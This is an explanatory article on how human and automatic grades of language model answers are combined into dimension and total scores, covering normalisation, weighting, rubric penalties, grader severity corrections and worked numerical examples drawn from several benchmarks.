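# Combining human grades into dimension scores and total scores for language models

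## The steps from a graded answer to a total score

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. One way to find out how good its answers are is to give it a fixed set of questions and have people grade what it writes. This often produces thousands of grades, which few people want to read one by one, so evaluators average them into a few scores for particular abilities, such as reasoning or writing, and frequently into one total score for the model. The arithmetic is simple, but it involves several decisions, and two evaluators who make them differently can rank different models first even when they start from identical grades.

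### From grades to a total

The smallest unit is the grade, the mark that one grader gives one answer, either overall or on one criterion. A criterion is a quality that graders judge separately, such as accuracy or fluency. Graders often work from a rubric, a written list of what earns or loses points on a question. In symbols, g_mqr is the grade that grader r gives model m's answer to question q.

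An answer usually collects several grades, because more than one person marks it or because each person marks several criteria. The evaluator combines them into a question score, x_mq, the single number for that answer. With R graders the usual choice is the plain mean:

x_mq = (g_mq1 + g_mq2 + … + g_mqR) / R

An evaluation can apply weights as early as the scoring of a single response. In *X-Intelligence 3.0* (2025), a report on a reasoning model for the semiconductor display industry, experts grade each response on several criteria, and the response's score is a weighted sum of those grades. Expert opinion also informed the choice of weights.

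Normalisation converts scores from different scales to a common one, usually 0 to 100. If a scale runs from a lowest mark a to a highest mark b, the converted question score is

z_mq = 100 × (x_mq − a) / (b − a)

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of these steps. Seventeen models answered 236 questions about language and literature, and human experts marked each answer from 0 to 2. Each model's overall score is its mean mark divided by 2, as a percentage. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 72.3%, a mean mark of about 1.45.

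A capability dimension is a group of questions, or a criterion, that the evaluator reports as one ability. Its dimension score, S_d, is the normalised average for dimension d. For a group of n_d questions,

S_d = (sum of z_mq over the questions in d) / n_d

The total score, T, is the single number made from all the dimension scores:

T = Σ w_d S_d, with Σ w_d = 1

The stated weight w_d is the share that the formula gives to dimension d. S_d and T are scores for a single model, so T_A and T_B are the totals of models A and B.

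The formula is much older than language models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for ranking countries on things like innovation or competitiveness, gives the same weighted sum and describes it as by far the most widespread linear method. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to quality metrics at two levels. It averages 16 metrics of syntactic quality into one dimension score, then averages three such quality scores and a validity score into a total, so each syntactic metric carries 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64 of the total. The paper presents equal weighting as a transparent baseline, citing a lack of evidence for favouring any metric. Other benchmarks use more levels, such as *CUGE* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2021), which builds scores up from dataset to task to capability to overall.

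### Two things called a dimension

Evaluators use the word "dimension" for two ways of grouping the same grades. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which applies OpenAI's medical benchmark to a clinical assistant, uses it for both. Its "key dimensions" are the theme of the question (emergency referrals, for instance) and the axis, which is a behavioural attribute of the answer.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of European business decisions, has 413 questions in four domains: 74 in finance, 85 in marketing, 113 in business and 141 in product. Two experts graded every answer from 1 to 5 on five attributes: domain knowledge, localisation, reasoning, communication and actionability. An attribute is a criterion applied to every answer, so each model gets 413 × 2 = 826 grades on each attribute. A domain is a group of questions, so the number of grades behind its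 score depends on how many questions people happened to write for it. Each model gets 74 × 2 × 5 = 740 grades in finance and 141 × 2 × 5 = 1,410 in product.

When graders apply every criterion to every answer, each criterion has the same number of grades, even if groups of questions differ in size. Sometimes, though, a criterion applies only to certain answers. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI emotional companionship, scores a capability only where a stated condition makes it applicable and averages over the applicable capabilities. The number of grades can then differ between criteria, just as the number of questions can differ between groups.

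Groups can also overlap. In LALA, a question can belong to more than one category, so the three broad categories hold 177, 96 and 77 questions, a total of 350, although the benchmark has only 236. Averaging the three category scores would count some questions two or three times. Foster and colleagues avoid this by computing the overall score directly from the questions.

Grouping the same grades by criterion and by domain can reveal different weaknesses in one model. In EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did relatively poorly on communication among the criteria and in finance among the domains. Many evaluations collect the data needed for both groupings. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, had graders give one to three stars on five criteria across 17 types of question. Because the same person grades every criterion on a given answer, the criterion scores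 tend to rise and fall together, so five of them contain much less information than five independent scores would. In EuroExec, the correlation between the grade on one criterion and the mean of the other four ranged from 0.63 for communication to 0.82 for actionability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

### A worked example

In an invented example, models A and B answer six questions, four in reasoning and two in writing. Two graders mark each reasoning answer from 0 to 10 and each writing answer from 1 to 5.

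| Question | Dimension | A: grades | A: question score | A: on 0–100 | B: grades | B: question score | B: on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | 9, 8 | 8.5 | 85 | 6, 7 | 6.5 | 65 |
| 2 | Reasoning | 7, 8 | 7.5 | 75 | 5, 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | Reasoning | 7, 7 | 7 | 70 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 4 | Reasoning | 4, 6 | 5 | 50 | 3, 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | Writing | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 62.5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 100 |
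| 6 | Writing | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 37.5 | 4, 4 | 4 | 75 |

Grades to question scores, for A on question 1: (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5.

Converting A's question scores to the common scale gives 100 × (8.5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 85 for question 1 and 100 × (3.5 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 62.5 for question 5.

Question scores to dimension scores:

- A, reasoning: (85 + 75 + 70 + 50) / 4 = 70
- A, writing: (62.5 + 37.5) / 2 = 50
- B, reasoning: (65 + 50 + 35 + 30) / 4 = 45
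- B, writing: (100 + 75) / 2 = 87.5

Dimension scores to totals, with a weight of 0.5 on each dimension:

- T_A = 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60
- T_B = 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 87.5 = 66.25

B comes first by 6.25 points.

### Why evaluators compute both

In the table, A leads in reasoning and B leads in writing, so ranking them overall requires somebody to decide how much reasoning and writing each count toward a total. Anyone who has to choose one model to buy or deploy needs that decision, as does anyone who publishes a league table. The OECD handbook similarly argues that a single index for comparing countries supports decisions, is easier to read than a long list of indicators, and can track progress over time.

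Developers use totals in this last way while they build a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how its developers compared model variants by rescaling each benchmark result between a lower and an upper reference score and combining the results. As development went on, they used stronger models for the upper reference. Raising the upper reference lowers the score of any unchanged model above the lower one, so the report warns that totals are directly comparable only under the same set of references.

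Dimension scores are useful because a total can hide a serious failing. B's total of 66.25 looks respectable, but B would be a poor choice for a firm that wanted a model for reasoning. LALA has a real example, in which Foster and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as an automated judge alongside the human graders. On questions of literary analysis, the marks Sol gave averaged 83.7% for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for coverage of the expert's ideal answer. The unweighted mean of the three is 49.4%. Only the separate scores show that the models stayed on topic but left out most of the required analysis, which is information a developer could act on.

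Some evaluators choose not to publish a total. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports results by ability because its aim was to learn where models excel or struggle, not to name a winner. *CompanionBench* requires results to always be reported by slice (by scenario or by capability, for instance) rather than as one aggregate. Among people who build country indices, the main objection to totals is that the weights are arbitrary. This objection is valid, but it seems weaker than its supporters claim, because a reader who must choose between two models will weigh reasoning against writing anyway, just without recording the weights. Publishing the total with its weights and the dimension scores addresses most of the concern.

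### What the formula leaves open

The total score T = Σ w_d S_d depends on at least four decisions: the scale, the way of counting questions, the weights and the rule for combining dimension scores. Each of these decisions can reverse the order of A and B.

If the evaluator forgets to normalise, A wins instead of B. A's raw averages are 7.0 in reasoning and 3.0 in writing, and B's are 4.5 in both, so the equally weighted totals are 5.0 for A and 4.5 for B. But B's 4.5 in reasoning is below the middle of a scale from 0 to 10, while its 4.5 in writing is close to the top of a scale from 1 to 5.

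The total also depends on how questions are weighted. The totals of 60 and 66.25 are averages of dimension averages, so each dimension counts equally, whatever its size. A pooled average is taken over all questions (or all points), so larger dimensions count more. Pooling the six normalised question scores gives A 380 / 6 = 63.3 and B 355 / 6 = 59.2, which again puts A ahead, because four of the six questions test reasoning. LALA's overall score is a pooled average, while the business process benchmark averages its dimensions equally.

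The ranking also depends on the weights. If reasoning has a weight of 0.6 and writing 0.4, both models score 62, and any heavier weight on reasoning puts A first. The OECD handbook points out that equal weighting is still a weighting, and that all weights are essentially value judgements. A dimension's stated weight may also differ from its effective weight, which is the share of the differences between models' totals that the dimension accounts for. With a weight of 0.5 on each dimension, writing moves the gap between the totals by 18.75 points in B's favour and reasoning moves it by only 12.5 in A's, because the two models' scores are further apart in writing.

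Last, the evaluator can combine the dimension scores without adding them. A weighted sum allows compensation, where a high score in one dimension makes up for a low score in another, and B's first place depends on this. If each model's total is instead its lower dimension score, A gets 50 and B gets 45. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* lists whether a surplus in one indicator may cancel a deficit in another as a question to settle before aggregating.

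Evaluations of language models set minimum scores in different ways. *X-Intelligence 3.0* reports, next to its weighted sum, the share of responses that score at least 2 on each of accuracy, comprehensiveness and usefulness, on the grounds that users dislike marked weaknesses. Arnal and colleagues count a EuroExec question as solved only if the mean rubric score is at least 3.0 and the answer also meets at least 60% of a checklist written by the question's author. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have mean rubric scores of 3.91 and 3.78, about 3 points apart on a 0–100 scale, but they solve 51.3% and 34.1% of the questions. Part of that wider gap comes from the checklist, where GPT-5.5 is about 7 points ahead, and part comes from the pass mark, because a small difference near the threshold can decide whether a question counts as solved.

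Two properties of the data also limit what any total can show, whatever the formula. The first is the maximum grade. B has full marks on question 5, so a better writer could not have scored higher there. When many scores crowd near the maximum and no longer separate models, evaluators call it a ceiling effect. The second is chance. A different pair of writing questions, or a stricter grader, would have produced different numbers. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error in an estimated score, and it tends to be largest in dimensions with few questions. If one grader had given B's answer to question 5 a 4 instead of a 5, B's total would have dropped by 3.125 points, half of its lead. A one-point change in a single reasoning grade moves the total by only 0.625. Published benchmarks have many more questions, but their smallest categories can be just as sensitive to a single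 grade. LALA's category for cognitive pragmatics has two questions, so one step on the marking scale for one answer shifts a model's score there by 25 points.

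## From several graders' judgments to one score per question

In the worked example, the question score was the mean of two grades. Averaging is reasonable only if an 8 from one grader means about the same as an 8 from another. This depends on what the evaluator asks graders to record, who the graders are and which answers each of them sees.

### Stars and rubric points

Human grading of open-ended answers mostly takes one of two forms. In the first, graders use a scale with a description for each mark. The graders in LLMEval, for instance, gave an answer one star for accuracy if it was "completely wrong", two if it was "partially correct" and three if it was "completely correct". The descriptions are the same for every question, so each grader has to decide what counts as partially correct in a translation or a proof.

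In the second form, somebody writes a rubric for each question, and graders only decide which of its items, including the penalties, apply to the answer. OpenAI's HealthBench is the model for much of this work in medicine. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, puts its size at 48,562 physician-written items for 5,000 health conversations, with a language model doing the checking. The usual formula for the question score is

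x_mq = (points earned − penalties) / (maximum positive points), cut off at 0 and 1

The cut-off turns any result below 0 into 0 and any result above 1 into 1, though no result can exceed 1 because an answer cannot earn more than all the positive points. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to each of 2,756 medical cases, with items worth between −10 and 10 points, and then averages over the cases. The formula would divide by zero if a rubric contained only penalties, so *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, starts such a score at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty points that the answer triggers.

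The example below uses the point values from Gumus's own benchmark, which asks AI agents what the medical evidence says about a treatment. A full rubric has 12 positive points: 3 for the direction of the effect, 2 for its size, 2 for how certain the evidence is, 1 for wording that matches that certainty, 1 for a reason to doubt the evidence, 2 for relevant sources and 1 for harms. The penalties are 6 points for a source that the agent invented or never retrieved, 4 for an irrelevant source, 3 for overclaiming, 3 for advice to a specific patient and 2 for refusing to answer. The four answers in the example are invented.

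| Answer | Points earned | Penalties | Before the cut-off | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, but misses the wording and the reason for doubt | 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Right on direction, size and harms, with one invented source | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on direction, but invents a source, overclaims and advises a specific patient | 3 | 12 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

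The third answer could hurt somebody, but it scores 0, the same as the harmless fourth answer. Because of the cut-off, the averages don't show this difference either. If models A and B both give the careful answer to half the questions, and A gives the dangerous answer to the rest while B leaves them blank, both average 0.42. Without the cut-off, A would average 0.04.

Some benchmarks therefore allow negative question scores. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, keeps them on the grounds that a wrong answer padded with fabrications is misleading and not just unhelpful. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which grades research reports written by AI agents, also lets scores fall below 0. The drawbacks are that one terrible answer can cancel several good ones and that the lowest possible score differs from question to question.

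*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, proposes a version that takes the lowest possible score into account, which can naturally be written as (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest). In the example the lowest score is −18 points, so the dangerous answer gets (−9 + 18) / 30 = 0.30 and the empty one gets 18 / 30 = 0.60. This separates the two, though readers may be surprised that an empty answer earns 60%. *PRBench* argues for this version on the grounds that rubric writers can phrase the same requirement as a reward for avoiding a problem or as a penalty for having it, and under the usual formula adding penalties automatically lowers average scores.

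By contrast, *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, sets the question score to zero if the answer contains a single critical error, however good the rest of it is.

Recording what went wrong seems more useful than any of these adjustments. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies unmet items on three of its five dimensions as omissions or errors. When 30 models planned the initial work-up of a cancer patient, they omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong. When they assigned the stage of the cancer, they omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. Low scores on the two tasks would look much the same, but errors are more likely than omissions to lead to the wrong treatment.

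### What LLMEval-1 found about its graders

LLMEval-1 (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested its graders as well as its models, which are now long out of date. Twenty college students wrote 453 questions, and 12 models answered each one, giving 5,436 answers. Three graders working onsite gave each answer stars for accuracy, informativeness, fluency, logical coherence and harmlessness, so the design called for 5,436 × 3 × 5 = 81,540 grades. The graders received tasks at random and did not know which model had written each answer.

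Zhang and colleagues measured the graders' accuracy and consistency. A grade counted as accurate if it lay within one standard deviation of the average grade for that answer. About 2% of tasks were repeated, and consistency was the share of identical grades on those repeats. The onsite graders had an average accuracy of 0.892, and the least accurate reached 0.825. Members of the public, who compared pairs of answers on a website, did much worse, with a lowest accuracy of 0 and a lowest consistency of 0.3.

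These figures measure agreement, not correctness. A grader who noticed an error everyone else had missed would have counted as inaccurate. The onsite graders also knew they would lose part of a small payment if they agreed too little with the others, so they had a reason to give the expected grade.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the graders did miss errors together. For factual questions, coding and mathematics, they normally saw a hint with the right answer. Without the hints, their scores were 9.79% higher on average, presumably because they overlooked factual mistakes. That rise is larger than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the study's overall ranking. It could also distort comparisons between dimensions. If graders have hints for mathematics but not for poetry, a lower score in mathematics may partly reflect better-informed grading.

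### Strict and lenient graders

Averaging can remove differences between graders only under certain conditions, and it cannot remove a mistake that all graders share. The most familiar difference is severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) defines a severe grader as one who consistently gives lower marks than others regardless of the quality of the answer. The paper also describes centrality, the habit of using only the middle of the scale, which makes good and bad answers look more alike than they are.

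A simple way to write severity down is

g_mqr = t_mq − s_r + chance error

where t_mq is the grade that an average grader would give the answer and s_r is the severity of grader r. Leaving chance aside, the gap between two models' question scores is then

x_Aq − x_Bq = (t_Aq − t_Bq) − (s̄_A − s̄_B)

where s̄_A is the mean severity of the graders who marked A's answer, and s̄_B is the same for B. Suppose that both answers deserve 70 out of 100, that a strict grader takes off 8 points and that a lenient one adds 4. If the strict grader marks A and the lenient one marks B, B leads by 12 points. If the same split holds throughout the test, adding questions does not help.

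Differences of this size are realistic. Gumus cites an evaluation programme in which two human reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people grade translations from 0 to 100, two graders of the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average in a run with the ordinary protocol. When one grader marked the same translation twice, the marks differed by only 5.9 points.

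Differences in graders' severity can also affect dimension scores, for example if lawyers grade the legal questions and doctors grade the medical ones. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, had a separate group of experts check the translated questions in each language. The Swahili experts gave the lowest mean mark for accuracy, 4.50 out of 5, but changed only 1.8% of the words, while the Thai experts gave 4.71 and changed 9.1%. *HealMed* therefore warns against treating these marks as a calibrated ranking of the languages.

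### Three corrections

The most direct remedy is for every grader to mark every model. Then s̄_A equals s̄_B, and severity no longer affects the gap between the models. Graders can mark different questions, as long as the same people mark all the models' answers to a given question, as in *Contrastive ESA*, where one grader sees several systems' translations together. This correction is probably preferable where the budget allows, because it needs no statistical model. It does not correct for a grader who is strict with one model in particular, and scores on dimensions marked by different graders remain hard to compare.

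The second remedy is to standardise each grader's marks:

u_mqr = (g_mqr − mean of r's grades) / (standard deviation of r's grades)

Standardizing replaces each grade with the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its grader's average. This is common in machine translation, where *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) still used it. It corrects for both severity and centrality, provided that all graders see answers of similar quality.

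Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, showed that standardising grades can distort scores when graders see batches of different quality. WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which ranks translation systems by human grades. A grader's average depends on both the grader's severity and the quality of the translations in the batch, and standardising removes both effects. In Knowles's example, a grade of 50 becomes 0 in a batch with grades of 25, 50, 50 and 75, 0.39 in a batch with 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch with 25, 50, 75 and 100. A system therefore scores higher when the other translations in its batch are worse. If a grader sees only one model, its standardised average from that grader is exactly 0, whatever its quality.

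Knowles then recomputed WMT's rankings for 2018 to 2020 without the grades for the human translations included for comparison. If standardising corrected only for differences between graders, the order of the machine systems should have stayed the same. The order changed in 4 of the 21 language pairs where graders saw sentences separately and nearly every batch included every system. It changed in 18 of the 25 where graders saw whole documents and a batch could hold only some of the systems. Many, but not all, of the changes were swaps between systems of nearly equal quality. The official winner for Chinese to English in 2020 lost its clear lead when Knowles lowered the marks of the human translations. Knowles suggests having all graders mark a shared calibration set and computing each grader's mean and standard deviation from it, or at least grading all systems on the same documents.

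The third remedy estimates severity and quality together. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989), predicts how likely a grader is to give grade k instead of the next one down:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to get high marks on the criterion, ρ is the grader's severity and τ_k is the difficulty of the step from grade k−1 to grade k. Software finds the values that best fit all the grades. Suppose that θ − δ − τ_k is 1. For a strict grader with ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so when the grade is either k−1 or k, it is k 62% of the time, compared with 82% for a lenient grader with ρ = −0.5. Because ρ is estimated separately, evaluators can compare answers on θ, which is adjusted for the graders' severity.

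Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried this on an OpenAI dataset in which 15 people graded summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The summaries came from 19 sources, including several language models. On plain averages, T5 ranked first among the language models, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback took the top two places, ahead of the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had to fit the statistical model separately for each source because they could not estimate a version that included a term for the source. The new order is therefore better evidence that graders' severity can change a ranking than that those two models were the best.

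The Rasch model also needs overlap between graders. If one group of graders marks a set of answers that nobody else marks, we cannot tell from the data whether the graders are strict or the answers are poor. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe three to five graders per answer as typical, with enough shared answers to link all the graders. The basic formula also treats each grader's severity as fixed, although it can drift during a long project.

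### Whether stars can be averaged

Everything so far has treated a grade as a number, but strictly speaking, stars give only an order. The mean counts the step from "completely wrong" to "partially correct" and the step from there to "completely correct" as one star each, though the two steps may not be the same size.

Suppose model A gets two stars on each of two questions, while model B gets one star on the first and three on the second. Both average two stars. Now let one star count as 0, three stars as 1, and two stars as some value v in between. A then averages v and B averages 0.5, so A scores higher if v is above 0.5 and B scores higher if it is below. The value of v could be close to 0 for a dosage calculation, where a partly correct answer may be useless, and 0.8 for a list of ideas.

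The objection is correct, but it matters only for some pairs of models. If 60% of A's answers get three stars, 30% two and 10% one, and B's shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, A scores higher for every possible v. On a three-star scale, the order can depend on v only if one model has a larger share of both three-star and one-star grades than the other.

A second reply comes from the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, gives the sufficiency of sum scores as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. Sufficiency means that if the Rasch model holds, and the same graders mark every language model on the same questions, the sum of a language model's grades contains all the information in those grades about its quality. This is true even if the steps τ_k are unevenly spaced. Ranking by the mean is then the same as ranking by estimated quality, and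 the two language models with an average of 2 would get the same estimate.

This reply depends on the Rasch model fitting the data, which somebody has to check. It also justifies only the order of the models, while a weighted total depends on the distances between them. In practice it is reasonable to average stars and then check whether the ranking changes when the middle grade gets a different value. Rao and Callison-Burch make this check easy by requiring an explicit value between 0 and 1 for each option. Rubric points involve the same kind of assumption, because somebody decided that the direction of an effect is worth three times as much as its harms.

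### How far automatic graders reproduce expert grades

Experts are expensive, so most of the rubric benchmarks above use a language model to check the items. An automatic grader has a severity, like any other grader. If it grades every model equally strictly, its severity doesn't affect the differences between their scores. Strictness that varies with the criterion, the language or the model is a problem.

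*HealMed* found large differences of this kind. Medical experts and a language model marked the same 45 answers in each of three languages, from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Negative differences in the table mean the language model was stricter than the experts.

| | Chinese | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean of all criteria | 4.36 | 4.68 | 3.84 |
| Automatic grader, mean of all criteria | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.85 |
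| Difference, all criteria | −0.44 | −0.76 | +0.01 |
| Difference, agreement with the reference answer | −0.62 | −1.04 | −0.02 |
| Difference, clinical consensus | −0.29 | −0.62 | −0.01 |
| Automatic score within one point of the experts' | 88.9% | 64.4% | 95.6% |
| Concordance coefficient (1 is perfect) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The experts scored the Japanese answers 0.84 points higher than the Thai ones, while the automatic grader scored them only 0.08 points higher. Replacing the experts with the automatic grader would therefore have changed the conclusion about the two languages. It is not obvious which difference is closer to the truth, since different experts presumably marked each language and those who marked the Japanese answers may have been lenient. Their marks were also so close to the maximum that there was little variation for the automatic grader to match, which probably lowers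 the coefficient of 0.11.

Agreement also depends on what the grader has to judge. In the cancer-care benchmark, three experts and a language model checked the same rubric items for 108 answers. The model agreed with an expert on 80.1% of the items, and two experts agreed with each other on 84.0%. Agreement between the model and the experts was 91.2% on whether an answer respected safety limits but only 69.0% on whether it judged the patient's current state correctly. The experts agreed with each other on just 69.3% of the latter items, so a better automatic grader could hardly have agreed with them much more often. On the three dimensions with four possible outcomes, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's agreement with the experts was within about 1.3 percentage points of the experts' agreement with each other. Most of the overall gap must therefore come from the two dimensions with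 yes-or-no items, even though those items look easier to judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar spread on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference grades. Their automatic grader matched the reference on 87% of yes-or-no judgments of factual accuracy. On four criteria with ordered steps, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, but was within one step in 85% to 93%. Overall it was too lenient by 0.17 on a 0-to-1 scale, whereas the grader in *HealMed* was too strict in two of three languages. Sachdeva (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted many-facet Rasch models to hate-speech ratings from nine language models and found that they differed systematically from human graders in severity and in how they used the scale. An evaluator therefore can't apply a single correction to all automatic graders.

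A few items can account for much of the disagreement between graders, and grading errors affect scores more when the items carry heavy penalties. When Gumus had a second language model grade the same answers, it agreed with the first on 94% of item decisions. Most of the disagreement concerned the 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source, and that was enough to change the ranking of the agents.

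Rubrics also move some of the subjectivity from grading answers to writing the rubric. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had two clinicians and a language model each write a rubric for the same medical case, and used one automatic grader to apply all three. In the later experiments, rankings from the two clinicians' rubrics correlated at only 0.38 to 0.43, and rankings from a clinician's rubric and the language model's correlated at 0.42 to 0.46. Shah and colleagues attribute the similarity between these two ranges partly to better rubrics from the language model and partly to a ceiling effect, since the median score had risen to about 95% and small differences decided the order.

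Good agreement on one set of models may not carry over to the next. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) measures agreement. The institute uses Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that suits ordered grades, and typically gets values of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets. When a new system is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from a new model family, experts grade 50 of its answers on each question set, and the institute compares their grades with the automatic ones. Fifty answers should be enough to notice a large overall shift, but if they are spread over ten dimensions, each dimension has only five, which is too few to find a shift confined to that dimension.

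## Putting scores on a common scale

Every answer now has a question score, but the scores may be on different scales. One dimension may run from 1 to 5 stars, another from 0 to 12 rubric points, and a third may be the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a model got right. Most methods of converting them keep the formula from the first section but don't always use the lowest and highest possible grade as its end points:

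z = 100 × (x − L) / (U − L)

Here x is a model's raw score in a dimension, L is the raw score that becomes 0, and U is the raw score that becomes 100.

| Method | L | U | Depends on which models the evaluator tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the maximum | 0 | Highest possible mark | No |
| Subtracting the lowest mark first | Lowest possible mark | Highest possible mark | No |
| Subtracting the score of random guessing | Expected score of a guesser | Highest possible mark | No |
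| Dividing by a reference model's score | 0 | Reference model's score | Only on the reference model |
| Min-max | Worst model's score | Best model's score | Yes |
| Z-scores | Average of all models | Average plus one standard deviation | Yes |

Z-scores leave out the factor of 100, so a model one standard deviation above the average gets 1.

As long as L and U are the same for all models, the formula preserves their order within a dimension. Each raw point becomes 100 / (U − L) points on the common scale, which can affect which model ranks first only when the evaluator adds dimensions together.

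### Scales that do not start at zero

The simplest method divides by the highest possible mark b:

z = 100 × x / b

A perfect score is always 100, but the method treats 0 as the lowest mark, and many human grading scales have no 0. In LLMEval-1, a completely wrong answer got one star out of three for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report mean accuracy for 12 models, from 1.933 stars for ChatYuan-Large to 2.709 for GPT-4.

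| | Mean stars | Divided by the maximum | Lowest mark subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that is always completely wrong | 1 | 33.3 | 0 |
| ChatYuan-Large | 1.933 | 64.4 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2.709 | 90.3 | 85.5 |
| Gap between ChatYuan-Large and GPT-4 | 0.776 | 25.9 | 38.8 |

The last column uses z = 100 × (x − 1) / (3 − 1). ChatYuan-Large scored below the middle of the scale, although its 64.4% looks like a modest pass. Ratios are even less reliable. GPT-4's accuracy is 1.4 times ChatYuan-Large's by the first method and 1.8 times by the second, so a claim that one model is "40% better" than another may mostly reflect where the scale starts.

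If every dimension uses the same scale, as in LLMEval-1, dividing by the maximum makes all the scores look better but doesn't change the order of the totals. Dividing by the maximum is a problem when an evaluator mixes scales, because it leaves them with different ranges. A 1-to-3 scale then runs from 33.3 to 100, a range of 66.7 points. The range is 80 points for a 1-to-5 scale, 85.7 for a 1-to-7 scale (which HKU Business School's *Evaluation Strategy* gives as an example for its judges), and 100 for a 0-to-10 scale.

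Suppose an evaluator grades reasoning from 1 to 5 and writing from 1 to 3 and weights them equally. Model P averages 4.2 in reasoning and 2.0 in writing, while model Q averages 3.4 and 2.45. If the evaluator converts each average to a percentage by subtracting the lowest mark and dividing by the range, P gets 80 and 50 and Q gets 60 and 72.5, so Q leads by 66.25 to 65. If the evaluator divides each average by the maximum mark instead, P gets 84 and 66.7 and Q gets 68 and 81.7, so P leads by 75.3 to 74.8. Dividing by the maximum makes the longer scale count 1.2 times as much as the shorter one, which gives reasoning an effective weight of about 0.55 and writing 0.45.

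LLMEval-2, a test of 20 models in the same study, seems to have combined marks from different scales by dividing them by the maximum. Graders gave up to 5 points for an objective question and up to 14 for a subjective one. GPT-4's mean marks were 81.0% of the maximum on objective questions and 90.2% on subjective ones, and its published total of 86.72 lies between the two. The lowest-ranked model got 62.98. The automatic grader's instructions start every criterion at one star, so if the human graders' scale did too, part of that 62.98 comes from the minimum marks that every model receives.

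Subtracting the lowest mark fixes this and has no drawbacks, provided that people know what the lowest mark is. The LLMEval project's own website, *Leaderboard*, describes LLMEval-1's scale as 0 to 3. A reader who trusted it would think ChatYuan-Large's 64.4% was its position within the usable range.

The method needs a lowest mark that is the same for every question, which rubrics with penalties may not have. It also can't correct for marks that graders never use. If nobody ever gives 1 out of 5, the marks run from 2 to 5 and the dimension's scores span 75 points instead of 100.

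Another way to bring different scales together is to count passes:

z = 100 × (answers with a mark of at least c) / (all answers)

LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark from the LLMEval project, converts marks on two scales into percentages of usable answers. A language model marks most answers from 0 to 5, and people mark the answers to one group of questions from 0 to 7. The benchmark counts an answer as usable if its mark is at least 4 on the first scale or 5 on the second. The percentages are easy to read and don't depend on which models took part. But they depend on the judgment that 4 out of 5 is as good as 5 out of 7, although the first is 80% of the maximum and the second 71%. They also discard the difference between a barely usable answer and an excellent one.

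### Subtracting the score of random guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the lowest score that a model can realistically expect is the score of a guesser. If each question has k options, a guesser gets a share c = 1/k right, and the corrected score is

z = 100 × (x − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if x is below c

This formula follows from assuming that a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then x = s + (1 − s)c, and solving for s gives (x − c) / (1 − c). The corrected score therefore estimates the percentage of answers that the model knows. This estimate is too high when the model can rule out some wrong options instead of guessing blindly. For example, a model that can always rule out two of four options, but no more, will get 50% right on average and a corrected score of 33.3, although it knows none of the answers outright.

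The best-known use of the correction was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models run by the AI company Hugging Face until 2025. The leaderboard graded all its tests automatically. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the example of GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where an accuracy of 60% becomes a score of 46.67. For tests with free-form answers, such as the mathematics test MATH, the leaderboard set the guessing score to 0.

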